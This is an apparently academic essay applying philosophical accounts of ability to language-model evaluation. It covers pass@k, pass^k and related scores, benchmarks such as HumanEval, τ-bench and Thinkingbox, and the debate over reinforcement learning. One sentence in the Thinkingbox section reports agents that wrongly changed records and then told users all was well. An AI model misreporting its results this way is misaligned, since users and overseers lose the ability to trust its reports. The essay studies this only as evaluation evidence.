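Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, does not use a separate layer of options. On her account, a person has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. For example, a darts player can hit the bullseye if she hits it in enough of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

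How high the proportion of successes must be and which situations are relevant both depend on the context. The person's physical condition stays fixed across the relevant situations, and in some contexts her surroundings do too. Jaster calls the proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the person's track record in the actual world, which is only evidence for it. Similarly, four successes in five samples are only evidence for a prompt's success rate.

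Applied to language models, Jaster's account is that a model has an ability if its mean success rate over the relevant prompts is high enough. Models A and B of the previous section have the same low mean, so they have the ability to the same degree, which for most purposes is hardly at all. Someone who has model A's one good prompt will find this odd. That person could reply that only that prompt is relevant in their context, which Jaster's account allows, but then the choice of domain serves the purpose that the quantifier over options served in Brown's account.

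A language model has no obvious counterpart to a darts player's intention. The nearest is probably the request in the prompt, so the relevant situations would be those in which someone has asked the model to do the task.

### Local control and global availability

Kikkert argues that using one proportion conflates two ways success can be robust. One surgeon may have a better record across all patients, while another has a better record on patients of one type. Each is in a sense more able than the other, and we can express this with a proportion by changing the domain. But Kikkert thinks a proportion still misses the difference between success that a person controls and success that merely has good odds.

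Kikkert calls the first dimension local control. A person has it if they can act in a way that succeeds in all of the nearest situations, where conditions differ only slightly. The second dimension, global availability, increases with the range of circumstances in which the act is open to them. Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of ability. The first three examples in the table are Kikkert's.

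| Kind of ability | Example | Nearest claim in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Has the option | Rolling a six with a fair die | Some–some |
| Has the option, with local control | A learner who can park safely here but not in most places | Some–all |
| Generally has the option | Rolling less than six | Most–some |
| Generally has the option, with local control | An experienced driver parking | Most–all |

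The four kinds match the corners of a smaller grid and have the same logical relations as those corners. The examples of the learner and the die show that neither control nor wide availability implies the other, and the same is true of some–all and most–some.

This translation treats circumstances as prompts, which keeps the analysis within a single task. Prompts could instead count as options, since a person chooses them. Circumstances would then be tasks, and "generally has the option, with local control" would mean that for most tasks there is some prompt that never fails. Kikkert's account doesn't determine which translation is right, because a prompt is partly a choice and partly a condition under which the model works.

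She requires success in all of the nearest situations, rather than just most, because small risks add up. A translator who exercises her ability on each sentence of a text should also be exercising it on the whole text. But if each of 100 sentences has an independent 1% risk of error, the chance of a faultless text is only about 37%. Under a "most" standard, two steps are enough to cause this problem. A model that completes each of two independent steps on 60% of samples meets the standard for each step, but it completes both only 36% of the time. This is a serious objection to using "most samples" as the standard for each step of an agent's run, which may contain hundreds of steps.

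Kikkert presents her view as less demanding than Brown's, because only the very nearest situations count. That restriction excludes many situations for a person but very few for a model under random sampling. Two samples on the same prompt differ only in which tokens the software picked, and it is hard to think of a nearer situation. On a strict reading, a prompt with a success rate of 0.99 therefore gives no local control, so the translation has the same problem as Brown's account.

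### A defence of simple possibility

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, thinks the simple account is right and its critics have confused two readings of "can". Maisy stands in front of a safe and doesn't know that its combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, which would open the safe, so in a weak sense, which Schwarz calls effective, she can open it. In a stronger sense, which he calls transparent, she can't, because no decision available to her would give her good reason to believe that the safe was about to open.

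Both senses use the same quantifier over situations, "some", but they differ in what counts as doing the thing. The strong sense requires a possible situation in which Susie opens the safe as the result of a decision that warrants believing that she will open it, provided that opening it is in her power at all. She has no such decision available, and neither does the card player who wants a red card, but the card player who will take either colour does. So the strong sense gives the answers Kenny wanted without a second quantifier.

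Schwarz has two main arguments for analysing ability as simple possibility. The first is that "can" has many uses, as in "hydrangeas can grow here", and it would be strange if the word's logic changed when we applied it to people. The second is that some ability claims are true even when the agent is far from reliable. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he did so only under very special conditions. Similarly, if a model proved a hard theorem once in a thousand runs, it seems perverse to deny that it can prove the theorem. But an account that requires a high proportion of successes implies that it can't, unless the domain is narrowed until the proportion is high.

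The weak sense counts some strange things as abilities. In his 2021 post *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz imagines a program that takes any text and returns a random string of symbols. The simple account suggests that this program can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English, and Schwarz is not comfortable with that result. He considers excluding situations that contain a remarkable event of very low probability. The program could then produce a particular string of gibberish but not the translation, even though the two may be equally improbable.

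A limit on the number of samples works better here. In any number of samples that someone could actually draw, the program has practically no chance of producing either the translation or the particular string of gibberish. This rules out both without anyone having to decide which events are remarkable.

The strong sense doesn't match any column of the grid, because it is about what someone has reason to expect. Schwarz accepts that a novice could hit the bullseye even in the strong sense if a time traveller told her that her next dart would hit it. For a prompt, that person would have to be the user. A user who knows that a template works on 95% of samples has good reason to expect a right answer. So does a user of model B who can draw 50 samples and has a program that checks them, but without the program she is in Maisy's position.

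### An account written for language models

In 2024 the philosophers Harding and Sharadin drew on this literature to explain what it means for a language model to have a capability. They define the model as the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat the template, the temperature and the other software around that function as background conditions, not part of the model. To test a capability, an evaluator also has to choose how to generate tasks and what counts as success on each.

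Harding and Sharadin begin with what they call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most people in machine learning hold. On this analysis, a model is able to do a kind of task if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across tasks of that kind. (Philosophers also use "orthodox" for the simple possibility account, which is different.) The analysis has two layers, first "some" over conditions and then "reliably" over tasks. It doesn't separate repeated samples from different tasks. Their proposed protocol takes one output for each task under each set of conditions.

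Because "some" comes first, one set of conditions must work for the whole range of tasks. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from tasks to prompts, which removes the effect of the order. If every task has some prompt that works, a function that looks up the right prompt for each task is a single strategy that works for all of them. The order makes a difference only if strategies have to be simple, as templates are.

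Their own objection to the orthodox analysis concerns coincidental success. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he memorized the labels of these vases earlier, or because the forgeries in this batch happen to be the worn ones and he is sorting by wear. Either way, he has not shown that he can detect forgeries. Language models have done both. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts such as counting shared words, and its performance fell on examples built to defeat those shortcuts. GPT-4 had memorized much of a dataset meant to test reasoning about causes.

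Harding and Sharadin define capability using a conditional. A model has the capability if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the tasks: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing the task, the model succeeds. For convenience, they call such an output a case of "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions.

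They also offer a behavioural test for it. An output counts as directed at the task if it changes when the evaluator changes the task and stays the same when she changes only the wording. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The test doesn't require the answer to be right, so a model can try and fail. The evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set.

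This explains some things that a success rate alone doesn't show. If safety training leads a model to refuse 95% of one kind of harmful request, and it succeeds on 90% of those it attempts, its overall success rate is only 4.5%. Harding and Sharadin would say that the training has mostly changed how often the model tries and has left its capability in place. They also suggest that putting solved examples in a prompt helps the model attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it does.

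The test works less well with random sampling, since an answer may change on a second run by chance. Suppose a model gives the right sum on 20% of samples and spreads the other 80% evenly over 80 wrong answers. An evaluator draws one output, rewords the question and draws another. Both outputs are right 4% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer 0.8% of the time. If she keeps only the outputs that stayed the same, about 83% of them are right, and a model that is wrong on four samples out of five looks reliable. Harding and Sharadin do warn against trusting results when the model "tries" on only a narrow range of tasks, and here the evaluator has discarded 95% of the outputs. But it would be better to draw many samples for each wording and see whether the share of each answer changes between wordings.

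Conditionals about trying also face an old problem because they can be true of someone who is unable to try. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a man with a phobia of red candy, who would presumably take a piece if he tried but can't bring himself to try. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt a harmful task, the model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could borrow the idea of a practically available action and measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. A capability claim would then require some prompt on which an attempt is probable enough, as well as success on most attempts.

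### Which prompts and samples to count

Harding and Sharadin's examples also show how easily a claim becomes trivial when its quantifiers range over everything. They describe a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. With unlimited retries, even UNIFORM can do any task that has a written answer. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right answer takes five, counting the one that ends the text. Its success rate is one in 10²⁵. At a billion samples a second, a right answer would take over 300 million years on average, so UNIFORM would not count as able to do the task under any realistic limit on samples.

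Limiting the number of samples doesn't rule out the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that can follow this instruction gives the right sum every time, so "some prompt, all samples" is true even if the model can't add. The other example asks for a random number between 50 and 60. If the model picks evenly among the eleven numbers, it outputs 57 on about 9% of samples and has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 50 samples.

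Requiring the same template to work on other sums rules out both prompts, since neither would give reliable answers to 24 + 34 and similar sums. It doesn't rule out a strategy that looks up each answer and writes it into the prompt. To exclude that strategy, the people or programs that write the prompts must not use the answers. Some cases are still unclear, because a prompt can include a hint or the first half of the working without stating the result. An evaluator who allows hints should say so, since the claim is then about what the model can do with those hints.

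"All prompts" has the opposite problem. Consider "Whatever I ask, output 12. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows the instructions gets the sum wrong. Unless the domain excludes such prompts, "every wording works" is false of almost any useful model, for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Kikkert makes a related point about people. Being unable to hit fastballs in the dark doesn't count against a batter's ability to hit them, because ability depends on success in circumstances that are normal for the activity. This suggests limiting the domain to prompts that ask for the task and leave the model free to do it.

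However, that restriction can be abused. If an evaluator may call a prompt abnormal because the model failed on it, the claim that the model succeeds on all normal prompts becomes trivially true. The evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts count as normal before seeing the results.

A claim about "most prompts" depends on how wordings are counted, and there is no natural way to count them. If four out of ten wordings usually work, the claim is false. If three copies of a successful wording are added with different punctuation, seven out of thirteen work and the claim is true. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list in advance or by weighting each wording by how often people use it. Jaster says that the proportion in her account will also need weights.

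| Quantifier | Trouble if the domain is unrestricted | Restriction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some sample | True of UNIFORM | A stated number of samples, too small for guessing to succeed |
| All samples | False of a prompt that fails once in a million runs | A stated number of runs, or a failure rate that counts as negligible |
| Some prompt | True because of "output 57" | Templates written without the answers and tested on other tasks of the same kind |
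| Most prompts | Depends on how many near-copies the list contains | A fixed list, or weights that reflect use |
| All prompts | False because of "output 12" | Fair requests for the task, chosen before the results are known |

The table omits "most samples" because a success rate already settles it, given the temperature and the scaffold. A claim about harmful capabilities may call for a threshold much lower than one half, but its domains need to be specified just as carefully. The restrictions for both quantifiers apply to each reading in the grid. For example, a some–most claim about addition could be that at least one of twelve templates, all written without the answers, produces the right sum in at least half of samples at temperature 1, for this pair of numbers and for others like it.

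## Scores from repeated samples

An evaluator who uses one prompt per task quantifies only over samples. Most published results of this kind use pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k samples, or pass^k, the probability that all k samples succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. At k = 1, both equal the mean success rate.

### From code generation to customer service

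Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) used the idea behind pass@k before it had that name. In *SPoC*, they built a system to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into working C++. The system proposed up to 100 translations of each line and tried combinations of them, likeliest first. Each trial compiled one program and ran it on a few public test cases. The system then submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Using only the top translation of each line, it succeeded on about a quarter of the programs. With a budget of 100 trials, its best version succeeded on 44.7%. They called this score the "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials.

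Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit Kulal's team with pass@k but used a different procedure. They drew independent samples from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, whereas the earlier system searched through a ranked list. They also counted a problem as solved if any sample passed its unit tests, which check a program's behaviour on particular inputs, so nobody had to choose one program to submit. They describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

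Averages like these combine problems with very different success rates. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The scores below are calculated from those rates.

| Success rate | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| 0.17 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
| Mean of the three | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.116 |

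At k = 100, a problem that Codex usually fails counts as much as one it usually solves.

The best temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller models Chen and colleagues tested, 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A higher temperature helps when k is large because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. If a report gives each score at its own best temperature, the scores are based on different success rates, even though the model is the same.

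*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for work in which every attempt affects a customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An agent talks to a customer played by another language model, and has to follow a written policy while changing orders or bookings in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61.2% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

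If every task had the same success rate, pass^8 would be 0.612⁸, or about 2%. The observed pass^8 is poor for a shop but far above 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The prompt in τ-bench is only partly fixed. Every run uses the same policy, starting database and customer instructions. But Yao and colleagues sampled the customer's messages at temperature 1 and the agent's at temperature 0, so much of the variation between runs probably began with the customer's wording. Their pass^8 is therefore the probability that the agent succeeds in all of eight differently worded conversations about one request, as they intended, and not the probability that eight samples on one prompt all succeed.

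Faulty tasks can also lower pass^k. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs and traced four to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. An ambiguity that causes an occasional failure hardly changes pass@8, but it can make eight successes in a row unlikely.

### Estimating the scores from n runs

Suppose an evaluator has run a task n times, with c successes, and wants pass@k or pass^k for some k no larger than n. She could look at the first k runs and ignore the rest, but that wastes data. It is better to consider every possible group of k runs. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n, k) groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates for the task are then

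pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the mean over tasks.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the estimates would average out to the true value. A group of k independent runs contains only successes with probability pᵏ, where p is the success rate, so the expected share of such groups is also pᵏ, even though the groups overlap. The same argument applies to pass@k, since a group contains only failures with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues prove the pass@k result by summing over the possible values of c, and Yao and colleagues give both formulas.

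If eight of ten runs succeed and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. Of these, 56 contain only successes, and none contains only failures, because only two runs failed.

| | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 1 − 0/120 = 1 | 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 |
| pass^3 | 56/120 = 0.467 | 0.8³ = 0.512 |

The shortcut treats the observed rate c/n as if it were the true success rate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer for developers, gives (c/n)ᵏ as the formula for pass^k, which is biased upwards. Suppose n is 10 and the true success rate is 0.8, so that the true pass^3 is 0.512. When c is 9, the shortcut gives 0.729, which is 0.217 too high. When c is 7, it gives 0.343, which is only 0.169 too low. Its expected value is 0.549. For pass@k the shortcut is biased downwards, because on average it overestimates the chance that all k samples fail.

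With many runs and a small k, the bias hardly matters. In the explainer's example of 70 successes in 100 runs, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.343 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.339. The explainer then describes 0.343 as the chance that an agent will handle three consecutive booking requests, which is correct only if the requests are equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on half of all requests and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 0.5, but its chance of handling three random requests is 0.125.

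An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single task. In the worked example, the estimated pass@3 is 1 only because there were just two failures, so every group of three samples includes a success. The errors largely cancel when the estimates are averaged over hundreds of tasks.

The formulas also require n to be a number of independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which an evaluator runs an agent once, sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that passed, and calls the result pass@5. A program that passes four of ten tests then scores 1 − 6/252 = 0.976, and one that passes two of five scores 1, even though both programs failed their task. Unit tests on one program all check the same attempt, so counting them gives the evaluator no information about what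 a second attempt would do.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three artificial agents on ten tasks, with eight runs per task. The mistaken method gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0 to 0.13. They say current benchmarks make this mistake, but a simulation can't show how common it is. They also ran a real agent once on each of five software-repair tasks. On average it passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it solved only one task.

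The corrected score's name, reliability@k, is misleading because the score is still the probability of at least one success in k runs. An agent that fails 80% of the time has a reliability@5 of 0.67.

### What the two scores quantify over

Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, while pass^k requires all k to be correct. Both scores use a fixed prompt for each task, so neither quantifies over prompts. A good result supports the claim that some prompt works, but not that most do, and a poor result doesn't rule out that another wording would work.

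Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten coding tasks, eight times each, under two system prompts that differed only in the identity they gave the agent. The model's pass@5 was 0.988 under one prompt and 0.793 under the other. With only ten tasks, two that failed under one prompt would be enough to explain the gap.

The choice of k determines which success rates matter. At k = 20, a task needs a success rate of 0.034 to have an even chance of at least one success, but 0.966 to have an even chance of success on all 20 samples. So pass@20 depends mostly on how many tasks have success rates above a few percent, and pass^20 on how many have success rates close to 1.

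### Coding agents run ten times

Because Bjarnason and colleagues ran each software-repair task ten times with every combination of model, scaffold and temperature, 60,000 runs in all, they could use the unbiased estimators with n = 10. For two of the 12 combinations they report:

| | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

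If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. If it always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the others, its pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 would all be 34.4%. The real agent falls between these extremes.

The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1 for Devstral-2. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives this figure as the largest gap between best and worst cases.

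Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on agents report pass@1 from a single run per task. One run gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of pass@1, and no estimate of pass@k or pass^k for larger k. By their calculation, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about nine runs per agent. Detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36 runs.

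### Business tasks run twenty times

The scores differ most on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each task 20 times with 18 models. An agent talks to a simulated user and works with the records of a fictional retailer, hotel group, car insurer, bank or consultancy. A run succeeds only if the final records are exactly right, with no extra changes. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message also has to meet a stated requirement.

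| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Reported pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 17.60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 44 (8.7%) | 11.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 70 (13.8%) | 15.53% |

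Claude Opus 5 ranks first of the 18 on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on pass@1.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are the most instructive pair, because their mean success rates are about a point apart. Astra solved 231 tasks every time, 129 sometimes and 147 never, while Kimi-K3 solved 408 sometimes. With tasks in place of prompts, Astra resembles model A from the section on readings, whose success rates were all 0 or 0.9, and Kimi-K3 is closer to model B, whose success rates were all the same. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice for someone who can check the results and retry, and Astra for someone who needs the same task to work every time.

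The last two columns of the table should agree but mostly don't. When k equals n, there is only one group of k runs, so the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. For GPT-5.2 that is 44 of 507, or 8.7%. Li and colleagues report 11.75% because they used the shortcut (c/n)ᵏ. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, so it doesn't distinguish well between models on hard tasks. The shortcut gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 and one with 18 successes a score of 0.12. For GPT-5.2, partial credit for tasks it failed at least once adds the equivalent of nearly 16 solved tasks.

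With k this large, the bias is considerable. For a task with a true success rate of 0.95, the true pass^20 is 0.36, but the shortcut averages 0.52. The bias also affects the rankings. Kimi-K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the reported pass^20, but Opus 4.6 solved two more tasks in all 20 runs, a difference too small to support either order. The reported figure for Claude Opus 5 matches its exact count of 241. The shortcut would almost certainly have given a higher figure, so Li and colleagues may have computed that row differently. By count, Opus 5 leads Astra by ten tasks.

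Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. Li and colleagues counted server errors as failed runs, and if only 1% of runs hit such an error, an otherwise perfect agent would fail at least one of its 20 runs on 18% of tasks. As in τ-bench, the simulated user's wording also varied from run to run, and the user sometimes made things up. An automatic audit flagged unsupported or contradictory statements in 6.3% of the user's replies overall and in 23.9% of its replies in conversations with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower, but these errors may still have cost GPT-5.2 a perfect record on some tasks.

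### Between "some" and "all"

Neither pass@k nor pass^k matches "most samples succeed". A score called G-Pass@k does, or nearly. It is the probability that at least a share τ of the k samples succeed. If m is τk rounded up, the estimate for one task is

Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs over j from m to k. Each term is the share of groups with exactly j successes. With eight successes in ten runs, the 120 groups of three divide into 56 with three successes, 56 with two and 8 with one. So if τ is one half, G-Pass@3 is 112/120, or 0.933. With m = 1 the formula gives pass@k, and with m = k it gives pass^k.

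For small k, this is only a rough test of whether a prompt usually works. A prompt with a success rate of 0.6 usually works, but its chance of succeeding on at least half of the samples is 0.65 with three samples, 0.79 with 15 and about 0.98 with 101. As k grows, the score approaches the share of tasks whose success rate is above τ, a quantity Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@τ.

A worst-of-k score is the lowest mark a model gets in k runs of each task, averaged over tasks. When every run either passes or fails, this is the same as pass^k. If runs are given graded marks instead, a model whose three essays on one question earn 9, 9 and 4 out of 10 has a worst-of-3 score of 4 and a mean of 7.3 on that question.

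Pass^k is easy to confuse with the worst overall score in k runs of the whole benchmark. In its worst run, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym still solved 31.6% of the repair tasks, about twice its pass^5 of 15.5%, because different runs failed on different tasks. The two figures differ in the order of their quantifiers. Every run solved at least 31.6% of the tasks, but the solved tasks varied from run to run, and pass^5 counts only those solved in every run.

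In majority voting, the software draws k samples and returns the most common answer. Bjarnason and colleagues mention one version, self-consistency, as a way to benefit from randomness. Whether the vote is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The model from the previous section gives the right sum on 20% of samples and spreads the rest evenly over 80 wrong answers, so a vote among 50 samples will be right about 99% of the time. If half of the samples instead gave the same wrong answer, the vote would almost always be wrong. The success rate is 0.2 and pass@50 is practically 1 in both cases. A good voting score is therefore evidence that the right answer is the model's most common answer to this prompt, a claim that isn't in the grid of readings. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, so it suits sums better than programs.

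### Dice and checkers

Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that almost any process gets an impressive score at some fairly small k. If rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die counts as a success, the die's pass@100 is 99.4%, although it fails on 95% of rolls. Brooker adds that customers who get one good result in ten tries are not satisfied.

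Part of the objection is that a model can succeed by guessing, so k has to be small on tasks where a guess may well be right. An evaluator can also compare pass@k with the score expected from guessing, 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ, where g is the chance that one guess is right. A central question in the debate on reinforcement learning is how much a success at very large k shows about a model's abilities.

The other part is about usefulness. One success in 100 attempts is enough if something can identify it. For example, a die that opened a safe whenever it showed 20 would be useful to anyone with a few minutes to keep rolling it. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no people waiting on each attempt.

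Chen and colleagues measured how much the checker contributes. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. When they drew 100 samples and used the unit tests to select among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the sample with the highest average token log-probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%. The gain over one sample was about a sixth of the gain with tests, so a user who has no tests gets a result much closer to pass@1 than to pass@100.

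Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and a user keeps sampling until it accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

| Success rate (p) | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

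Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept some answer, but it doesn't change these figures. A lower success rate requires a better checker, so a high pass@100 with a low pass@1 is useful only with a very good one. Kulal and colleagues allowed for this by using public tests to choose the program and hidden tests to evaluate it. HumanEval uses the same tests for both, so a wrong program that passes them counts as a success.

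On some tasks, a checker is not enough because failed attempts do damage. Li and colleagues reset all the records before each run, but a hotel that let an agent try a booking change 20 times would be left with 20 sets of changes, unless it gave the agent a copy of its records to practise on. The agent's own report may not help either. On average, about a tenth of the failed runs in Thinkingbox changed the records in the wrong way, and in some of these the agent told the user that all was well.

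### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose dropping pass@k in favour of a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. The evaluator starts with a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, c successes in n runs give an average estimate of

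(c + 1) / (n + 2)

For eight successes in ten runs, the estimated success rate is 0.75, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0.48 and 0.94, a range called a credible interval. Hariri and colleagues treat a difference between two models as meaningful only if their credible intervals don't overlap.

The estimate increases with c, so for a given number of runs it ranks models in the same order as pass@1. Unlike a plain average, it comes with a measure of uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues found that the Bayesian estimate and the plain average both needed fewer runs than pass@k to produce a stable ranking, in simulations with known success rates and on problems from mathematics competitions.

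This is a good argument against using pass@k to find which model has the higher mean success rate. But someone with a reliable checker may want to know which model is more likely to produce at least one success in k samples, and ranking models this way gives a different order in Thinkingbox. The Bayesian method can address this question too. With the uniform prior, eight successes in ten runs give an expected pass@3 of 0.973, which is more sensible than the unbiased estimate of exactly 1, and an expected pass^3 of 0.453.

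The results depend on the prior, and Hariri and colleagues warn that someone could choose one to exaggerate a model's performance, so they want evaluators to document their choice. Even the uniform prior can be a poor fit. Under it, a model that has just solved a task 20 times in a row has only a 51% chance of solving it in all of the next 20 runs. The uniform prior also treats every number of successes from 0 to 20 as equally likely, which would put about 24 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks at each number. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs and 147 in none, so 51% is probably much too low for that model.

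## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a language model attempts many problems and a program checks each final answer by comparing it with the known answer or running unit tests. Training then makes outputs like those that passed more likely and outputs like those that failed less likely. Researchers agree that this usually raises pass@1. They disagree about whether it gives the model new capabilities or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "can solve", which some read as "some sample succeeds" and others as "most samples succeed".

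### Base models catch up at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the same models before that training, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. For mathematics, they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on problems ranging from school arithmetic to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. They also tested models on coding and on problems with images.

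The trained models led at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and, according to Yue and colleagues, overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves. At several stages of training, they tested it on Omni-MATH problems similar to the training problems and on MATH500, a separate and easier set.

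| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 rose throughout. Pass@256 fell by about five points on Omni-MATH, but on MATH500 it rose at first and ended less than a point below where it began. With five other training algorithms, pass@256 on Omni-MATH was between 67.0% and 69.7%, so some of the trained models did no worse than the base model at k = 256.

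On AIME24, the base Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make existing solutions more frequent and add no new ones. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of samples per problem.

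### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.1 on every task, and after training it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| k | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.500 |

The base model leads when k is 7 or more. Training has raised the share of tasks the model can solve from none to half if "can solve" means that most samples succeed, but has cut that share from practically all to half if it means that at least one of 50 samples succeeds.

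The pass@k curves can cross even if the trained model can still solve every task the base model can. Suppose a model picks between two methods at random. Method A solves 70% of tasks, and method B solves only the other 30%. The base model uses each method half the time, so its success rate is 0.5 on every task. Training raises A's share to 90%. The mean success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.66, but the rate on B's tasks drops to 0.1. The two models tie at k = 2, and the base model leads from k = 3. But with 50 samples per task, the trained model also succeeds at least once on nearly every task.

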